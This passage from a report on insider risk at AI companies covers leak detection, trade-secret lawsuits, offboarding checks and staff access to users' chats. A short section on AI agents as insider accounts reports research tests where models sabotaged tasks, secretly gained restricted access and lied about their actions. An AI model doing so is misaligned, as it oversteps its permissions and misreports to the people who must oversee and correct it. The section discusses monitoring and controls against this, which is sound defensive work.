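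The US Department of Justice has also opened a criminal investigation, according to a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried in The Currency's *US Justice Department opens criminal probe into Silicon Valley spy allegations*. A Deel spokeswoman said the company wasn't aware of any investigation, according to Calcalist's *Justice Department opens criminal investigation into Deel over espionage allegations*. In a separate case Rippling brought in Ireland, the High Court ruled in March that Rippling couldn't add individual Deel employees as defendants, The Currency reported.

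### Using AI to find leakers

Rippling reportedly started with leaked messages and worked back to the person who had searched for them. OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT for a similar purpose. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, its security team gives the text to the model, which looks for files and chat channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them, according to The Decoder, citing The Information.

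The report relies on one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. The report is still plausible, because OpenAI has advertised for someone to automate investigations from start to finish and use AI to improve security, although the ad doesn't mention searching for leakers.

AI is well suited to the search because reporters rarely copy a document word for word, and a language model can match paraphrases that a keyword search would miss. It could also help triage alerts by collecting the project assignments and messages that might explain them.

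A list of people who could have opened a document is only a list of possible suspects. In a company of 5,000, if 200 people had access to the source of one leak and 200 had access to the source of a second, about eight people would be in both groups by chance. If 4,000 people had access to each, about 3,200 would be in both, and the list would be nearly useless. Compartmentalizing information therefore helps investigators as well as preventing leaks. Even a short list can leave out the leaker, who may have heard the information in conversation.

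A model can also overstate a weak match, so an investigator should check every match against the original logs before naming anyone. The company should limit who can use the tool, since whoever runs it can search the whole company's email. Staff who know about the tool may stop putting their concerns in writing.

### AI agents as accounts

Many accounts at AI companies now belong to software that acts on its own. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a 2026 memo by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, notes that most US government definitions of an insider refer to a person or personnel. Programs built on those definitions may not cover AI models, even those that can open the same files as staff. The memo recommends testing models for misuse of their access, monitoring them continuously, and specifying in advance when to revoke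 that access.

In research tests, AI models have sabotaged tasks, secretly obtained restricted access and lied about what they did. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave this way in real use. The evidence doesn't support their stronger claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. A company still has reason to monitor AI agents, because an agent can also do a lot of damage by mistake.

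Each agent first needs its own identity. If it works through an employee's account, everything it does is logged as the employee's activity. An engineer whose agent reads 10,000 files overnight will look like a thief, and the baseline for the engineer's normal behavior will soon reflect mostly the agent's activity.

An AI agent's log should record its instructions as well as its actions, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent departed from its task or someone gave it a bad task. Each agent also needs a named owner, an employee who can explain what it is for and switch it off. When an agent starts another agent, the new one should get a separate identity and the same owner. If the owner leaves, the company has to find a new owner or shut the agents down.

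An investigation of an AI agent can follow the same steps as any other case until the interview. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but investigators can give the agent the same task 100 times in a sealed copy of the system and count how often it misbehaves, which is impossible with a person.

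## Engineers who leave for rival companies

An employee who has accepted a job at a rival has a use for their current employer's files and only a few days or weeks to copy them. Most people who leave don't do this, but the few who take files they shouldn't often do so between accepting the new job and leaving. A company therefore learns more from checking departures closely than from watching everyone equally all year.

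### Why departures are risky

Engineers know they are leaving before the company does. An engineer who has accepted an offer but not yet resigned keeps full access and looks like everyone else in the logs. Controls that begin on the day of resignation cannot stop anyone who copied files earlier. Linwei Ding, for example, finished his main series of uploads almost eight months before he resigned from Google.

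Recruiters and interviewers may be in touch with the engineer throughout this period. Interviewers want evidence that the engineer is good, and the easiest evidence to give is a description of recent work. An engineer who wants to impress them may reveal details of that work without being asked.

Share sales can affect when engineers leave. Employees at private AI companies receive much of their pay as shares, which they often can't sell until the company arranges a sale. Waiting for a sale gives them a reason to stay and keep out of trouble, but that reason disappears once they have the cash. The company should expect more resignations after a sale, though selling isn't suspicious in itself, since hundreds of people may sell in the same week.

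In some states, an employer could use a non-compete agreement to delay an engineer's move to a rival. California's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all such agreements, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. An AI developer in San Francisco therefore can't stop a researcher from immediately joining a competitor, only from taking or using its secrets. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they brought with them would be a problem.

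### What counts as a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly, or disclosing or using it without permission in similar circumstances. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a promise of secrecy, but not working out the same idea independently.

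Engineers can take their general skills to a new job, but the line between a skill and a secret is hard to draw. Knowing how to diagnose a failed training run is a skill, while the exact data mixture behind an unreleased model is probably a secret, even if the engineer carries it out only in memory. Knowledge of failed experiments can also be a secret. In its complaint against OpenAI, Apple (2026) claims "negative know-how", or knowledge of approaches it tried and rejected. A researcher who tells a friend at a rival that an idea didn't work may therefore be disclosing a trade secret.

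Because of the second condition, a company's insider-risk program can serve as evidence in court. Apple spends 11 paragraphs of its complaint describing its own program. Employees sign a confidentiality agreement and take a yearly course on protecting information. Only people currently working on a project can open its files, and an employee's badge may open only parts of a building. Suppliers have to track scrap from sensitive components. If a company can't show measures like these, it may lose its trade-secret claim even after proving that someone copied the files.

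Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect, but the company has to be able to prove that it used them, so it should keep signed agreements, training records and dated access lists. A rule that nobody enforces may help the defendant more than the company. Companies with open research cultures are at a disadvantage, because a list of 100 approved readers is much better evidence of secrecy than a folder that 5,000 people can open.

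A company that wins a trade-secret suit can get damages, a court order against using the secret and, if the theft was willful and malicious, additional damages of up to twice the original amount. The federal statute does not let a judge bar someone from taking a job. Any conditions the judge places on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not just on what the person knows.

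### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. According to xAI's complaint, Li had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. On July 25 he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and three days later he resigned. xAI also accused him of renaming and compressing files and deleting logs to hide the copying.

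xAI said it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from security software on employees' laptops. It said Li admitted taking files when it questioned him that week. The software had recorded what it was supposed to record, but 17 days passed before anyone acted on it. A review on the day Li resigned would have had to go back only three days.

In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Later that month, xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it was hiring staff from xAI to get xAI's secrets. The suit also accused other former xAI employees, including an engineer who had allegedly copied source code and a finance executive who knew how xAI built data centers so quickly. OpenAI denied the claims.

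Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had given no facts indicating that OpenAI encouraged them to steal or that they used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* also describes the judge's doubts at a hearing.

Lin's ruling did not clear the employees, but it shows that a case against the new employer is much harder to prove than one against them. A company can use its own logs to establish which files left and when, but the evidence of what happened next is in the rival's records.

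### Apple's claims against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, along with OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. The dispute is about the consumer devices OpenAI is developing, not AI models. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. All the defendants deny the allegations.

The most detailed claims concern Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI on January 22, 2026, after eight years. Apple alleges that he kept a work laptop and didn't answer messages about returning devices or scheduling an exit interview. Within hours of leaving, he allegedly told a colleague still at Apple, "I still have another computer". Around February 9, he found he could still open Apple's network storage because of a bug in its login system. He allegedly wrote "LOL" to the colleague. Apple says he downloaded dozens of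 confidential files over several weeks, including one compilation of more than a thousand pages.

Apple also alleges that Liu used the colleague's work laptop, coached her on copying files "to avoid trouble with the security team", and told her which confidential material to study before her own interview at OpenAI. She joined OpenAI in April.

Tan spent 24 years at Apple, oversaw product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple accuses him of using its internal code names in job interviews to ask about unreleased products. OpenAI also allegedly asked candidates for slides on their recent work and told them to bring prototypes and "actual parts" for show-and-tell sessions. One candidate said he hadn't known people could take such parts out of the office.

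Apple also alleges that Tan kept or obtained a "Need to Know" document describing the security checks it runs when someone leaves, and that he and his colleagues showed it to recruits before they resigned. If so, some departing employees knew about the checks in advance. A good offboarding check should work even on people who know about it. Searching the past year's logs meets that standard, because an employee who learns about the search can't change what the logs already contain.

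Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. At an October hearing, Apple's lawyer instead spoke of "a few bad apples" and said OpenAI knew who they were. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI's leaders directed those few employees. But 11 people are under 3% of the 400 who moved, and the number alone doesn't show that OpenAI had a policy of theft. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Apple supports its claims about Liu and Tan with messages and other details, while its claims against OpenAI as a whole are broader. xAI's first complaint failed on its claims against OpenAI as a whole, but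 Apple has a stronger argument because it accuses a senior OpenAI executive of asking for secrets himself.

OpenAI says it has "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" and accuses Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI and the two employees also say Apple built its case by monitoring Liu's personal messages without authorization after he left. Apple says it found the messages on laptops it owns. Both sides could be describing the same messages, since a personal account can keep syncing to a work laptop after its owner changes jobs.

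No court has decided whether OpenAI stole anything. On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to hand over some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three people under oath (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit*, 2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (iClarified, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). At the hearing on October 14, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information, but called Apple's request to inspect every device that held its secrets a "huge ask".

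In late November, Apple said the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, as quoted in Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Such an order protects the information until trial but isn't a verdict. The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

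### OpenAI's claim about an employee who returned to Apple

On October 14, hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation about a former employee who had returned to Apple. It told the court that the man, who had worked at OpenAI for six months, had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. The files allegedly included images of an unreleased device, manufacturing data and supplier details. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), OpenAI says he sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on June 2, his last day.

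OpenAI also claims that he gave a presentation about its plans to senior Apple leaders, including the vice president of operations in Asia. Apple replied that it had searched for confidential OpenAI information and found none. It said that the phone numbers OpenAI had identified didn't match the one he used for work at Apple, and that nobody had told it about the presentation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). The two accounts don't fully conflict, because the files could be in his personal accounts without ever having reached Apple's systems.

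OpenAI said it learned about the files through a forensic investigation "arising from this lawsuit". If its account is right, an employee with access to unreleased hardware sent himself more than 100 files around his last day before moving to a competitor, and OpenAI apparently didn't find out for about four months. It might never have found out if Apple hadn't sued. A routine review of departing staff should catch this kind of copying, because it was recent and went to personal accounts.

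OpenAI filed the accusation as counterclaims on November 27. It now suggests that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI in the first place", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI infers this from the timing, which would also fit an employee who disliked the new job and took files when leaving. Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's information and calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case.

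### Offboarding step by step

A company should write down its offboarding steps and apply them to everyone, including contractors and interns, so that following them doesn't feel like an accusation. People with access to more sensitive material can get a more thorough version.

When an engineer gives notice, the manager tells HR, and HR tells security the same day. Security preserves the engineer's logs, mailbox and file history, because many systems delete old records automatically. HR asks where the engineer is going, though the engineer may decline to answer.

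The company then decides what access the person still needs. Someone with two weeks left to hand over their work rarely needs model weights or other teams' unreleased research, so that access can end the same day. They can keep access to email and the handover documents.

Some companies immediately remove employees from the building if they are leaving for a competitor. *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) reports that Apple let Tan stay for a few months after he resigned in late 2023, but quickly showed out the head of its smart-glasses work, who was joining OpenAI, in June 2026. Apple now alleges that Tan emailed himself information about suppliers in the months before he left. Immediate removal prevents copying during the notice period but encourages people to hide their plans. Apple complains that OpenAI told recruits not to name their next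 employer, to avoid the "dreaded walk out", but an honest employee who wants to finish a project might also withhold the name. Paying people for their notice period while cutting their sensitive access on its first day seems a better compromise, because they lose no pay by being open.

Next, security reviews the person's recent activity for large downloads, files sent to personal email or cloud storage, and attempts to open projects the person doesn't work on. A 30-day review would have caught the copying that xAI alleges but missed Ding's main uploads. For people with access to the most valuable secrets, a year is more sensible, if the company keeps logs that long.

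These reviews produce far fewer false alarms per real case than monitoring the whole workforce. In the earlier invented example of a company with 5,000 staff, five of them malicious, about 8% of the detector's alerts were right. If four of those malicious employees are among 500 people who leave this year, the same detector flags, on average, 3.6 malicious leavers and about five innocent ones, so 42% of its alerts are right. At two hours each, the 500 reviews take 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person.

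The exit interview comes after the review, so the interviewer can ask about anything odd. The interviewer can also remind people what they promised to keep secret and ask if they have work files at home. Many will have some for innocent reasons. The company should make it easy to return the files without punishment, since someone who expects to be punished may delete the evidence or say nothing.

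Personal accounts need attention when an engineer leaves. OpenAI alleges that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, prevents them from properly separating work from personal data when they leave, and then keeps accessing the accounts. These claims about Apple are untested, but the risk exists at any company where staff mix the two. An employee whose family photos and work documents share a cloud account will need help separating them before leaving. It is easier to keep work out of personal accounts from the start.

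On an engineer's last day, the company collects every device and checks it against an inventory. If a laptop is missing, security should lock it remotely that day and keep asking for it. The company should not wipe and reissue a returned laptop right away, because investigators may need it. Keeping the laptops of people with sensitive access for six months costs little compared with a lawsuit.

All remaining access should end the same day. Disabling the main account isn't enough if the person is still logged in on a phone, has an API key, knows a shared password, owns an AI agent or belongs to a channel hosted by a supplier. Someone in security should then try the old credentials to confirm that they fail.

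Apple says it disables access to network storage when people leave, but a bug it didn't know about let Liu in anyway. An alert for any activity from a former employee's account or an unreturned laptop would have a good chance of catching such access, whatever left it open. It should produce few false alarms, because former employees have no reason to log in.

### Keeping a rival's secrets out

The company that hires the engineer can also be liable if it acquires or uses a trade secret that it had reason to know came from a former employer without permission. If a stolen design ends up in a product, a court may order the company to stop using it, even after years of work. Background checks won't show whether applicants have kept a former employer's secrets, so the company has to tell them what not to bring.

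A company hiring from a rival should warn the candidate in its first message and again in the offer letter. The warning should specifically tell them not to send their employer's documents, bring parts or code, or copy anything before they leave. The new hire then signs a statement that they have brought nothing from their old employer. The statement gives an honest person a reason to delete an old folder of work files and shows that the company didn't ask for them, though it won't stop a thief.

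Interviews need rules because a candidate who is trying to please the interviewer may reveal confidential information. Interviewers can set an invented problem or discuss a product that is already on sale. They shouldn't ask about unreleased work or use a rival's code names. The candidate's former colleagues are the riskiest interviewers, since they know which questions to ask and both sides may forget that they no longer work for the same company. A company can pair them with someone who has never worked for that rival and tell both to stop a candidate who starts to reveal too much. If it asks for a slide presentation, it should tell the candidate to include only public information.

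New hires should start on a clean company laptop that doesn't connect to their old cloud storage or personal email. This matters more in a company with open repositories and AI search tools. One engineer who uploads old notes to a shared folder can expose hundreds of colleagues to a rival's secrets, and an AI assistant may repeat the contents to people who don't know the source. The company would then have trouble proving that it developed a similar idea independently.

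Keeping dated records of how a project developed helps, as does putting a new hire on different work for a few months if their last job was nearly identical. The second measure delays the company's use of the experience it probably hired the person for, so it makes most sense for the few people who knew a rival's most valuable current secrets.

Some rivals' files will still get in by mistake. An employee who finds one should stop reading, leave it where it is because deleting it may destroy evidence, and call the company's lawyers, who can isolate it. The company should also answer letters from new hires' former employers. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 to ask what precautions it was taking and never got a reply. Replying might not have prevented the lawsuit, but it would have given OpenAI an early reason to look for Liu's alleged downloads, which Apple says were going on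 at about that time.

### Whether lawsuits are also meant to deter hiring

OpenAI argues in its counterclaims that Apple wants to frighten its employees out of leaving. It says that Apple, by mixing work with personal accounts, can accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft (CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*, 2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this argument, and it now makes a similar accusation against someone who left it for Apple. But the general worry is reasonable. Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees, partly because engineers are hard to keep and other legal protections for AI are weak (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

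A lawsuit can deter people even if it fails. An engineer considering a new job may see that a former colleague had to hire a lawyer, surrender a phone and answer questions under oath, all before any ruling. Where non-competes are void, a company could use that fear to discourage engineers from joining rivals, much as a non-compete would. This would harm the industry as well as the engineers, since the freedom to change jobs is part of how good ideas spread in Silicon Valley.

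The law offers defendants some protection. A judge can order a company that brings a trade-secret claim in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees, and Judge Lin's dismissal of xAI's first complaint shows that hiring a rival's staff isn't enough to establish theft. Even so, an accused engineer can't recover the months spent on the case. Defendants can also argue that a company waited too long to sue, but Dyck, a lawyer quoted in IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene* (2026), calls OpenAI's version of that argument "very weak" because continuing misuse restarts the time limit.

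Apple's claims about Liu are hard to dismiss as intimidation. If he kept a laptop and downloaded files for weeks after joining a competitor, almost any company would sue, whatever it thought about losing staff. The accusation of intimidation is stronger against claims that rely on how many people moved, or on things innocent employees also do, such as not naming a new employer or refusing to sign papers at an exit interview. A company that wants its staff to believe it is protecting secrets rather than punishing people for leaving should sue only over specific files or specific misuse, and let everyone else leave on good terms.

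## Employee access to users' conversations

The departing engineers in those lawsuits allegedly took their employers' secrets. An AI chat service also stores its users' conversations, which can include medical symptoms, legal trouble and unannounced business deals. Some staff and contractors need to read some of these chats for their jobs. An insider-risk program has to limit their access to what the work requires and catch anyone who reads chats for another reason.

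### How staff come to read chats

Abuse review usually starts with software that scores chats for signs of fraud, violence or other misuse. If the score is high enough, a human reviewer may open the chat. Anthropic says that only designated members of its Trust & Safety team can open consumers' chats this way, and only as needed. A company has good reason not to tell the user at that point, because a real abuser would switch accounts. The user may not learn of the review unless the company bans them.

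When a user asks for help with something like a missing chat, OpenAI lets authorized staff and outside service providers read content to answer the request. The user may not realize that the person helping can open the chat. Support staff can avoid surprising the user by asking permission to open a particular chat.

To debug a fault, such as a model suddenly answering in the wrong language, an engineer opens chats in which it happened. The users may never know, since they didn't report anything. OpenAI permits this kind of reading for problems that affect how its products work. It is probably the easiest kind to reduce, because engineers can often reproduce a fault with made-up text.

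To train a model, people rate its answers and write better ones. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that reviewers, including some who work for outside companies, read a subset of chats for this purpose. Google gives users a general warning not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Feedback can also send a chat to reviewers, and it may reveal more than the user expects. If someone rates an answer with Gemini's history setting turned off, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats along with the rating.

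Legal access starts with a subpoena, a warrant or a lawsuit. The company's lawyers collect the chats, and police or opposing lawyers read them. A court can forbid the company from telling the user. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI may also share data without a legal demand, for example to protect public safety.

Lawsuits can expose the chats of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve its chat logs, including ones that users had deleted. That duty ended in September 2025, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

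Employers may also be able to read the chats of employees who use ChatGPT through work, because OpenAI says that the administrators of a business account can access its members' content.

### What the companies' rules allow

The table compares published rules at five companies. OpenAI's entries come from its consumer help page, its privacy policy and its guide for developers who use its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. Anthropic's entries come mainly from its help pages, including *How long do you store my data?* on consumer accounts, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* on business accounts, and the summary *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

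The Meta entries come from a spokesperson's statement carried by Fortune China (2025). The xAI entries come from the company's European privacy addendum, a privacy policy it has since replaced (xAI, 2024), and a clause in its terms that the policy tracker ConductAtlas recorded. The addendum gives reasons for processing data, which aren't necessarily reasons for staff to read it. A dash means that the cited statement or clause doesn't cover the point.

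| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Privacy policy of September 10, 2026 | Privacy policy changes effective July 8, 2026 | Notice of October 13, 2026, and answers of October 26, 2026 | Statement of August 2025 | Terms as of October 4, 2026 |
| Default access | Authorized staff and service providers, as needed | No employee access | Reviewers read a subset of chats | Contractors read chats, with limits on the personal data they see | — |
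| Permitted reasons | Abuse, security, support, troubleshooting, legal matters, and training unless the user opts out | Feedback the user shares, enforcement of usage rules, and training if the user allows it | Improving services, safety, enforcing the terms, feedback | Improving training data, personalization | Improving the service, training, security (Europe) |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat; 30 days for temporary chats | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 5 years, de-identified, for training; up to 2 years if flagged | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if reviewed; 72 hours for temporary chats | — | — |
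| Deleted chats | Removed within 30 days, with safety, legal and de-identified exceptions | Removed within 30 days, with safety and legal exceptions | Reviewed chats stay for up to 3 years | — | Removal may take up to 30 days |
| Identifying details | May keep de-identified copies after deletion | Removes the user ID before training review and filters sensitive data | Removes the account link before chats go to service providers | Limits them, but allows some on personalization projects | — |
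| Business accounts | No training by default; API logs kept up to 30 days; zero retention for some | API data deleted within 30 days; zero retention for some | Work and school accounts may have other terms | — | Consumer policy of 2024 excluded business and API data |

Anthropic has the strictest stated default. Its main privacy page for consumers lists only two exceptions, for feedback and for enforcing its rules. But a separate page, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, adds that a small number of staff who work on model training can access chats from users who allow training. Anthropic removes the user ID first, so it may not regard this as access to someone's conversations. Still, a user who had read only the main page could reasonably believe that model training staff never read chats.

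Deleting a chat gives users less control than they might expect. If a reviewer has read a Gemini chat before the user deletes it, Google can still keep its copy for twice as long as it keeps ordinary chats by default. Turning off the history setting stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve the product, but not from reading them for safety. Anthropic can keep a chat for two years if its software flags it as breaking the company's rules, which could happen to a nurse's legitimate question about fatal doses.

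Business customers generally get stricter limits on employee access than individual users do. According to Usercentrics, a privacy-software company, OpenAI's staff may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover chats with the customer's permission, or when the law requires it. A bank can refuse to buy the service without such limits, but a person asking about a divorce has no similar bargaining power, even though the chat may be just as sensitive.

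### Reported incidents at AI chat providers

In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors for Meta were seeing chats from identifiable people. It spoke to four of them, hired through the training companies Outlier and Alignerr. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*, the four repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and two saw selfies that users had sent. They also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other Silicon Valley clients (Smith, 2025).

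Four people's accounts can't establish how often this happened, but Meta's reply supports the basic claim. Its spokesperson said that contractors may access certain personal information on projects that personalize its AI, though the company deliberately limits what they see and tells them how to handle it. The contractors were therefore doing assigned work, and better vetting would not have kept them from seeing the phone numbers. Meta would have had to remove those details before sending the chats, or use fewer real chats.

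Meta had a similar problem with its Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026, workers at Sama, a Kenyan company that labeled data for Meta, told reporters they had watched sensitive and apparently private footage from the glasses. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that Meta was punishing the workers, but workers at other contractors may think it was and keep quiet. Such workers are often the first to know that a filter has failed.

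In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided not to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

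OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the authorities, and police said the company contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) adds that some staff had recommended a report, but leaders applied a "higher threshold" that the chats did not meet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April. By then the company had changed its policy, and it said it would have sent the messages to police under the new one, according to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

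The staff who read Van Rootselaar's chats were supposed to read them, and any failure came afterward, when they had to decide what to do. Many people describe violence to a chatbot because they are writing fiction or are angry, and a company that reported all of them would send armed police to the homes of many innocent people. Rules on access can't settle whether to report a user, so the company also needs a written threshold for calling the police, a named person who decides, and a way for reviewers who disagree to get a quick second decision.

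Snooping means reading a chat without a permitted reason, for instance because it belongs to a former partner, a celebrity or a journalist. The Meta and OpenAI reports describe authorized reading instead. A lack of public reports of snooping at a chat provider would be weak evidence that it never happens, because users normally can't see who opened their chats and the company has little incentive to disclose it. In 2010, Google fired an engineer for breaking its privacy rules after reports that he had looked into teenagers' accounts, including their chats on its older messaging services.

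### Twitter, Uber and Ring

Three companies that grew quickly before the AI boom got into trouble over employees' access to user data. In 2019, US prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of collecting information on users for Saudi Arabia. One, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who helped keep the site running and had no need to see users' personal details. He allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including some that Saudi authorities had asked Twitter about.

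When Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah that December, he said he had acted out of curiosity, according to the criminal complaint. They took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, out of reach of the prosecutors who later charged him. The other employee, Ahmad Abouammo, managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, and prosecutors said he took a luxury watch and large payments. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Part of his appeal, over where prosecutors could try a charge of falsifying records, reached the US Supreme Court.

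Uber had an internal tool called "God View" that showed where its cars and customers were. In 2014, BuzzFeed News reported that an Uber manager in New York had used the tool to track a BuzzFeed reporter without her permission. Uber then announced that it had a strict policy against such lookups and that it closely monitored access.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2017 that Uber had falsely claimed to monitor employees' access to user data closely. Uber had built an automated system to monitor employees' lookups in December 2014, but stopped using it less than a year later. For about six months after that, it monitored only lookups of accounts belonging to a few prominent internal users, such as executives, unless someone reported a colleague. Uber settled with the FTC and accepted outside privacy audits for 20 years. In an earlier settlement with New York's attorney general,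 it had agreed to restrict access to location data.

The FTC alleged that every employee of Ring, which makes home security cameras, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could once watch any customer's videos. In 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, many from cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring's systems didn't detect this, and when a colleague noticed and reported it, her supervisor at first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring later fired the man. In 2023, it agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds and to delete certain data, though its owner, Amazon, denied breaking the law.

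Ring's case is the closest to what could happen at a chat service. The recordings came from private places, staff had a legitimate use for some of them, and the company had given everyone access because that was easiest. The FTC also alleged that Ring couldn't know how many other employees had done the same because it hadn't kept the necessary records.

Uber built a system to monitor employees' access to user data, then let it lapse. People have to review that access, and a company that is doubling in size often has more urgent work for them. An AI developer that builds good controls at 1,000 employees should expect the same pressure when it grows to 5,000.

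### Controls on reading chats

A company should start by giving nobody standing access to users' conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes a version of this for business data from its strongest models. No one can read the stored conversations by default. When software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the system records each viewing in a log they can't alter.

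The next control requires employees to give a reason for reading a conversation and link it to a ticket, a numbered record of the task. For example, if abuse-detection software flags a chat about counterfeit checks, the system assigns it to a reviewer, who can open only that chat and loses access when the ticket closes or after a day. A reviewer who needs the user's other chats has to say why and get approval.

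The way reviewers find chats also affects how easily they can snoop. If they can search by name or email address, anyone with a ticket can look up a neighbor. This is harder if the system assigns each reviewer the next chat in a queue, because a snooper would have to wait for the neighbor's chat to come up. Support staff and investigators will sometimes need to search for a particular account, but that should require separate permission.

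Masking hides names, phone numbers and other identifying details. Removing the account link, as Google and Anthropic do, isn't enough if the user has typed their own name. Software can replace names in the text, but it will miss some. If it caught 99% of identifying details and each chat contained five, about 5% of chats would still have at least one left. It would also miss a line such as "I'm the only heart surgeon in town", which can identify someone without a name.

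Some reviewers need to see the hidden details. For example, a reviewer deciding whether a threat against a school is real may need the school's name. The system can hide such details at first, let the reviewer reveal them one at a time, and log each request.

Access logs help only if auditors review them, as Uber's case illustrates. Those auditors shouldn't work for the manager whose team is doing the lookups, because a manager may miss the problem, as Ring's supervisor initially did. They can check every lookup automatically for a matching ticket and examine a random sample by hand. A 1% sample will almost certainly include someone who opens 1,000 chats improperly, but it has only about a 10% chance of including someone who opens ten. Auditors therefore also need targeted checks, such as reviewing any lookup of an account belonging to a colleague or a public figure.

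Customers can do some of the auditing themselves. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that gives eligible business customers a record of each time an employee views their content. The record arrives within two business days. It lists the message, the employee's department and the reason for access, which is either safety review or incident response, but not the employee's name. A customer can match the message to its own records and ask why anyone needed to see it.

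Customers still have to trust Anthropic to record every view. Those who hold their own encryption keys can partly check the record against their cloud provider's log, which shows when Anthropic used a key. But Anthropic's systems keep keys for short periods, so one log entry may cover several reads. The service excludes consumer plans and ordinary Claude Enterprise accounts.

Companies can answer many questions without anyone reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in a 2024 research paper, is a system for studying how people use Claude. An AI model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details, and the system groups similar summaries. A model then writes a description of each group, such as "help with tax returns". The system drops groups that are too small and checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. Staff see the descriptions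 and how common each kind of use is.

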